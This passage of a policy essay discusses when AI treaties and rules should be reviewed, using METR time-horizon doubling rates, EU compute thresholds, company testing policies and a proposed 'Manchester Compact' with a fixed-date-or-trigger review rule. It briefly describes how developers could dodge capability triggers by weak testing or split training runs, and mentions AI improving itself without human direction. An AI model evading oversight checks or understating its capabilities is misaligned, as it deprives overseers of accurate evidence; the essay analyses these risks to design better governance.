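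Forecasters have also revised their dates sharply after a single piece of evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shifted to earlier dates for an AI that could replace a company's best human researchers. The most optimistic about AI's speed had given even odds of this before 2029. After METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, all of them expected it in 2027. They may be right, but a treaty that had scheduled its reviews around their summer forecast would already need a new timetable.

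Progress could also slow, for instance if developers ran short of chips or money. The formula is therefore most useful for choosing the next review date. At each review, the parties can measure *D* again and calculate the date of the following review.

### Why a time horizon isn't a measure of risk

METR's tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check most of the answers. A model could help someone make a biological weapon without being good at long programming tasks. Risk also depends on who can use a model, what safeguards it has and how it behaves when nobody is checking. Two models with the same time horizon can differ greatly in all of these.

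Progress has been faster where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted. METR's latest tests included work that requires more judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models are improving at this too. METR rated newer ones "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

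The gap may be larger in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation from METR's data with figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on how the company's own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, while Naam's reading of the OpenAI data gives about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough because the 26.7 hours come from converting scores on other tests. Naam also considers the objection that some of the tasks in the company data may have been impossible. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. If that is right, rules about AI in ordinary workplaces need less frequent review than the 3.6-month figure suggests.

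A fourfold increase in an AI's time horizon can represent different amounts of progress at different times. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This affects today's models less, because their horizons are far above that range.

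The formula still has an advantage over a fixed threshold. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that changing the assumptions moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An interval of 7.2 months would therefore shift by about three weeks at most, while a trigger set at a horizon of 100 hours, for example, could go off more than four months too early or too late. Measuring growth since the last review avoids most of this problem, because the same error affects both measurements and largely cancels out. The error wouldn't cancel if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether it had.

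### The EU's computing-power threshold

The EU's AI Act already has a capability trigger, based on computing power. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It then takes on the Act's extra duties for the most powerful models, unless it persuades the Commission that the model doesn't belong in the group. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold.

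Computing power is easier to measure than ability, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But a threshold based on it becomes outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. Some researchers have recommended a tenfold increase in the threshold, to 10^26. At that growth rate, the computing power used to train leading models would also increase tenfold in about 20 months, so the Commission would soon have to raise the threshold again.

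The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, as it can the high-risk list, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Act has no formula for updating the threshold and no date by which the Commission must do so. Raising it automatically as training runs grow would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but would also exempt models as dangerous as those previously covered. Better training methods create the opposite problem, because they let developers get the same ability from less computing power.

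### How companies decided when to test again

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, required new tests every three months and whenever "effective" computing power, which accounts for better training methods, had grown fourfold. OpenAI's rule that year was to test whenever effective computing power had more than doubled. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after each sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training developers give a finished model.

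All three companies later loosened these rules. Anthropic extended its three months to six in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI dropped its multiple in favour of testing new frontier models before release, and Google DeepMind replaced its numbers with a promise to test regularly.

The companies had reasonable grounds for this. Effective computing power is hard to calculate, and a company learns little from running a full set of tests on a barely changed model. But outsiders can't check whether a company tests "regularly", whereas they could have checked whether Anthropic had tested within three months. The companies also gave themselves more freedom while their models were improving faster.

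### Approvals that lapse when something changes

Aviation regulators face a similar problem with software tools. Engineers use these tools to write or check the software that flies an aircraft, so they need to know that a tool they approved for one project is still reliable in another. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes how a standard called DO-330 deals with three situations:

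- If the tool, its version, its requirements and its operating environment are all the same, the earlier approval stands.
- If only the environment has changed, the approval stands if the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent.
- If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must analyse the effects and repeat the parts of the approval that the change undermines.

Even a tiny change can require new approval if it affects what the tool is supposed to prove, and a large change may need none if it doesn't. The applicant bears the burden of proof and loses the approval by doing nothing.

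AI rules could borrow that default. A developer's safety assessment would lapse after a major update, or when the model gained new tools or internet access, unless the developer showed that the assessment still applied. This would be more precise than reviewing every model on the same day. It would be harder to carry out than in aviation, because AI models can respond differently to the same input and developers can't trace each behaviour to a written requirement. As Zietsman notes, aviation's own standards bodies accept that their methods for ordinary software don't work for AI systems as a whole.

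The International AI Safety Report, a yearly review of the evidence backed by about 30 governments, has adjusted its timetable more informally. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and the next in February 2026. It added two short updates in between, on the grounds that the field was moving too fast for one publication a year. The October update covered AI's capabilities and the resulting risks, and the November update covered safeguards. Such updates need no negotiation, so experts can produce them much more often than governments can revise a treaty.

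### Measures that go stale or invite cheating

Tests become too easy as models improve. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Cotra gives an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take 13 months, so a trigger anywhere inside it would hardly have been more precise than a yearly date.

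METR has since added longer tasks, but they are expensive to make. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of work. The parties to a treaty that relied on such tests would have to pay for new ones before the old ones stopped being useful. The testers should also run the old and new tests on the same models for a while, so that a change of test isn't mistaken for a change in AI capability.

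A developer can avoid a trigger based on computing power by splitting a training run across several reporting areas, or by using a large model's answers to train a smaller one that stays under the limit. It can avoid a trigger based on tests of ability by putting little effort into the testing. METR's staff choose the tools each model uses and adjust them on practice tasks, because a badly equipped model scores lower than it could. A company that tests its own models could skip much of that work, and Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's old pause rule suggests why it might.

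Using several measures would make cheating harder, since a company would have to hold down its scores on all of them. A milder consequence would also help, because a company has less reason to hide a result that starts a review than one that halts its business.

### Who does the measuring

METR is a non-profit with limited capacity. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, METR skips some important models, and it publishes time horizons only for publicly available models. Companies have stronger unreleased models, so a trigger based on public measurements would probably go off late.

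Outsiders who study unreleased models need the company's cooperation. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up relied on internal evidence, and Naam criticises Anthropic for making METR remove the most compelling parts from the published report. The estimate was also uncertain, and Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic's own threshold is 2, near the middle of that range, which helps explain why Cotra and Anthropic could disagree about whether it had been met.

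A treaty would make it even harder to choose who measures AI capability. China is unlikely to let an American non-profit decide when new duties begin, and the United States would be no happier with a Chinese laboratory deciding. Several national institutes could each test the same models, and the treaty could use the median result so that no single institute could start or prevent a review. The institutes would need a legal right to test unreleased models, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that is probably the most experienced of them, tests models by agreement with their developers.

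### Companies need to know when duties begin

A company can't easily hire staff or redesign a product for a duty that might begin in three months or in three years. EU lawmakers took this seriously in 2026 when they chose fixed application dates over the Commission's plan to link the dates to the readiness of standards.

A trigger can still decide when governments review a rule if any new duties begin a fixed time after governments adopt them. If that time is six months, companies would have at least six months to prepare, and they could follow the published measurements to see a review coming. They would have less certainty than with a date in the law, though a date that lawmakers keep postponing isn't certain either. Governments would need a separate emergency power for dangers they must address sooner, such as a model that makes serious cyberattacks easy.

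### When institutions set the pace

A different objection is that capability is the wrong thing to tie dates to. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the models do, although they expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it a transformative technology. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to ask how trials could become faster, instead of assuming either that AI will remove such obstacles or that the obstacles will never change.

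They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

If they are right, many AI rules don't need a review every 7.2 months. The timing of reviews for rules on AI in hiring should probably depend on how many employers use it and how many applicants complain, which change more slowly than AI test scores. Reviewing such rules too often would also take time away from enforcing them.

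The argument is weaker for dangers that don't depend on society adopting AI. A criminal group can use a new model for a cyberattack on the day it comes out, and a developer can let AI do its research without waiting for hospitals or schools to change. Capability is the better guide for rules on these dangers. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously and want better ways to measure it. They also think society should put more effort into resilience, its ability to withstand harm and recover. Better cyber defences, for example, would help even if governments reviewed their rules too late.

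### How lead times limit the timetable

Frequent reviews are of little use if governments can't act on them in time. Suppose *L* months pass between a trigger and the new rule taking effect. The time horizon grows by 2^(*L*/*D*) in those months, so a government that wants the new rule in place before the horizon has grown by a factor *k* must set the trigger at

*k* / 2^(*L*/*D*)

EU lawmakers took just over eight months to amend the AI Act in 2026, which was fast by their standards. If *D* is 3.6, the horizon grows 4.7-fold in eight months. If *k* is 10, the trigger has to go off when the horizon has grown about 2.1-fold. If *k* is 4, that figure is below 1, which means the government should have started before it adopted the rule.

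Treaties usually take years, as the Pandemic Agreement and the first AI treaty did, and no trigger can come early enough to leave that much time. A treaty's members can respond within months only if they have agreed beforehand on what they may change without ratification, as the Montreal Protocol's members did.

Inspection technology also takes years. Ansari assesses 20 ways of using hardware to check how people use AI chips, and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. One is a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip that counts operations. Developing it would take 18 months to four years, and getting it into enough chips would take about four more. If governments started in 2027, metering would be widespread between about mid-2032 and 2035. Ansari also warns that the plan depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, which may no longer be true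 by then.

Some methods are available now. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic. It was 95% accurate in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to hide their work. Inspectors couldn't tell from power consumption alone whether the chips in a data centre were training AI or simulating the weather.

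An agreement reached in 2027 would have to rely on these methods at first. Its members could fund the chip meters immediately and postpone the duties that depend on them. Perfect security would be unnecessary if inspectors could tell when someone had tampered with a chip. Ansari compares this to how international inspectors monitor nuclear material.

### What Britain wants from the G20

In 2027 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered in September 2026 to use the presidency to help negotiate a global AI agreement, presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and called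 for a "Manchester Compact".

The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

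The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

Governments could act on incident reports and independent checks fairly quickly, because some countries already require them. The first aim, human control, is much harder. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Governments will therefore need to revise any standard for human control they adopt in 2027 as researchers learn more.

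Britain leads the G20 for only a year, which gives it a natural deadline, though not a hard one, because the next president could continue the talks. The G20 works by consensus and issues political declarations, not treaties, and the United States has already rejected central control of AI by international bodies. The November announcement included no review date or trigger for the compact.

### A combined rule for the Manchester Compact

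The compact could require a review on a fixed date or when AI reaches a set capability level, whichever comes first. Anthropic's 2023 policy worked similarly. The fixed date guarantees a review even if the tests fail or companies withhold their results, and the capability level brings the review forward if AI advances faster than expected.

Suppose leaders adopt the compact in November 2027 with these terms:

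- Governments review it after 12 months, or once the time horizon has grown fourfold since adoption, if that happens sooner.
- A panel of testing institutes has one month to confirm that the trigger has been met. Its finding opens the review without a vote, so no government can block it.
- Governments then have three months to agree on changes, which apply six months later.
- If they fail to agree, an interim rule applies from the end of the three months until they do.

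If the time horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows fourfold in 2*D* months, so the trigger comes before the fixed date only if *D* is below 6. With a doubling time of seven months, the trigger would come after 14 months, so the fixed date starts the review. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the trigger comes after 7.2 months, in the summer of 2028. The table compares this arrangement with a yearly review alone and gives the growth in the time horizon since adoption in brackets.

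| Stage, if the doubling time is 3.6 months | Combined rule | Yearly review only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review opens | Month 8.2 (5-fold) | Month 12 (10-fold) |
| Talks end, and the interim rule begins if they have failed | Month 11.2 (9-fold) | Month 15 (18-fold) |
| Agreed changes apply | Month 17.2 (27-fold) | Month 21 (57-fold) |

The trigger saves nearly four months and roughly halves the growth that happens before the new rules apply. But that growth is still 27-fold, and most of it comes after the trigger. Governments could set the trigger at a doubling, which would bring everything forward by another 3.6 months, but they might then start the next review before the changes from the last one applied. Making the rules broad enough to still work after a good deal of progress would probably help more than reviewing them constantly.

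The interim rule would have the largest effect on the negotiations, because it becomes the disagreement outcome. Suppose one government hosts leading AI developers and another wants strict rules. They value the possible results of a review as follows:

| Result | Government with leading developers | Government that wants strict rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A compromise on new rules | 5 | 7 |
| No agreement, and the old rules continue | 6 | 3 |
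| No agreement, and all rules lapse | 7 | 1 |
| No agreement, and developers must pause new models | 1 | 9 |
| No agreement, and outside experts must test new models before release | 4 | 5 |

If the old rules continue or lapse without a deal, the government with leading developers does better by refusing the compromise. If the default is a pause, the stricter government does better by refusing. Compulsory testing is the only default that leaves both governments worse off than the compromise, so both have a reason to settle. It would also give the negotiators evidence about the models they are arguing over.

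Real governments won't reveal numbers like these, and Britain would have to guess which interim rule had this effect. A harder problem is that the government with leading developers may not join at all, since in the table having no rules is worth 7 to it, more than it expects from any result of the review. Britain has offered other countries the use of its AI Security Institute, which might attract governments that can't test models themselves. The United States would probably want more, such as the same limits on China, or for other members to accept one set of test results so that its companies didn't have to repeat the tests in every market.

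If the United States refused the interim rule, Britain could leave it out of the G20 declaration and invite willing governments to write it into their own laws. The declaration could then contain just the fixed review date, the panel and the trigger. Those terms would commit a reluctant government only to attending a meeting earlier than planned.
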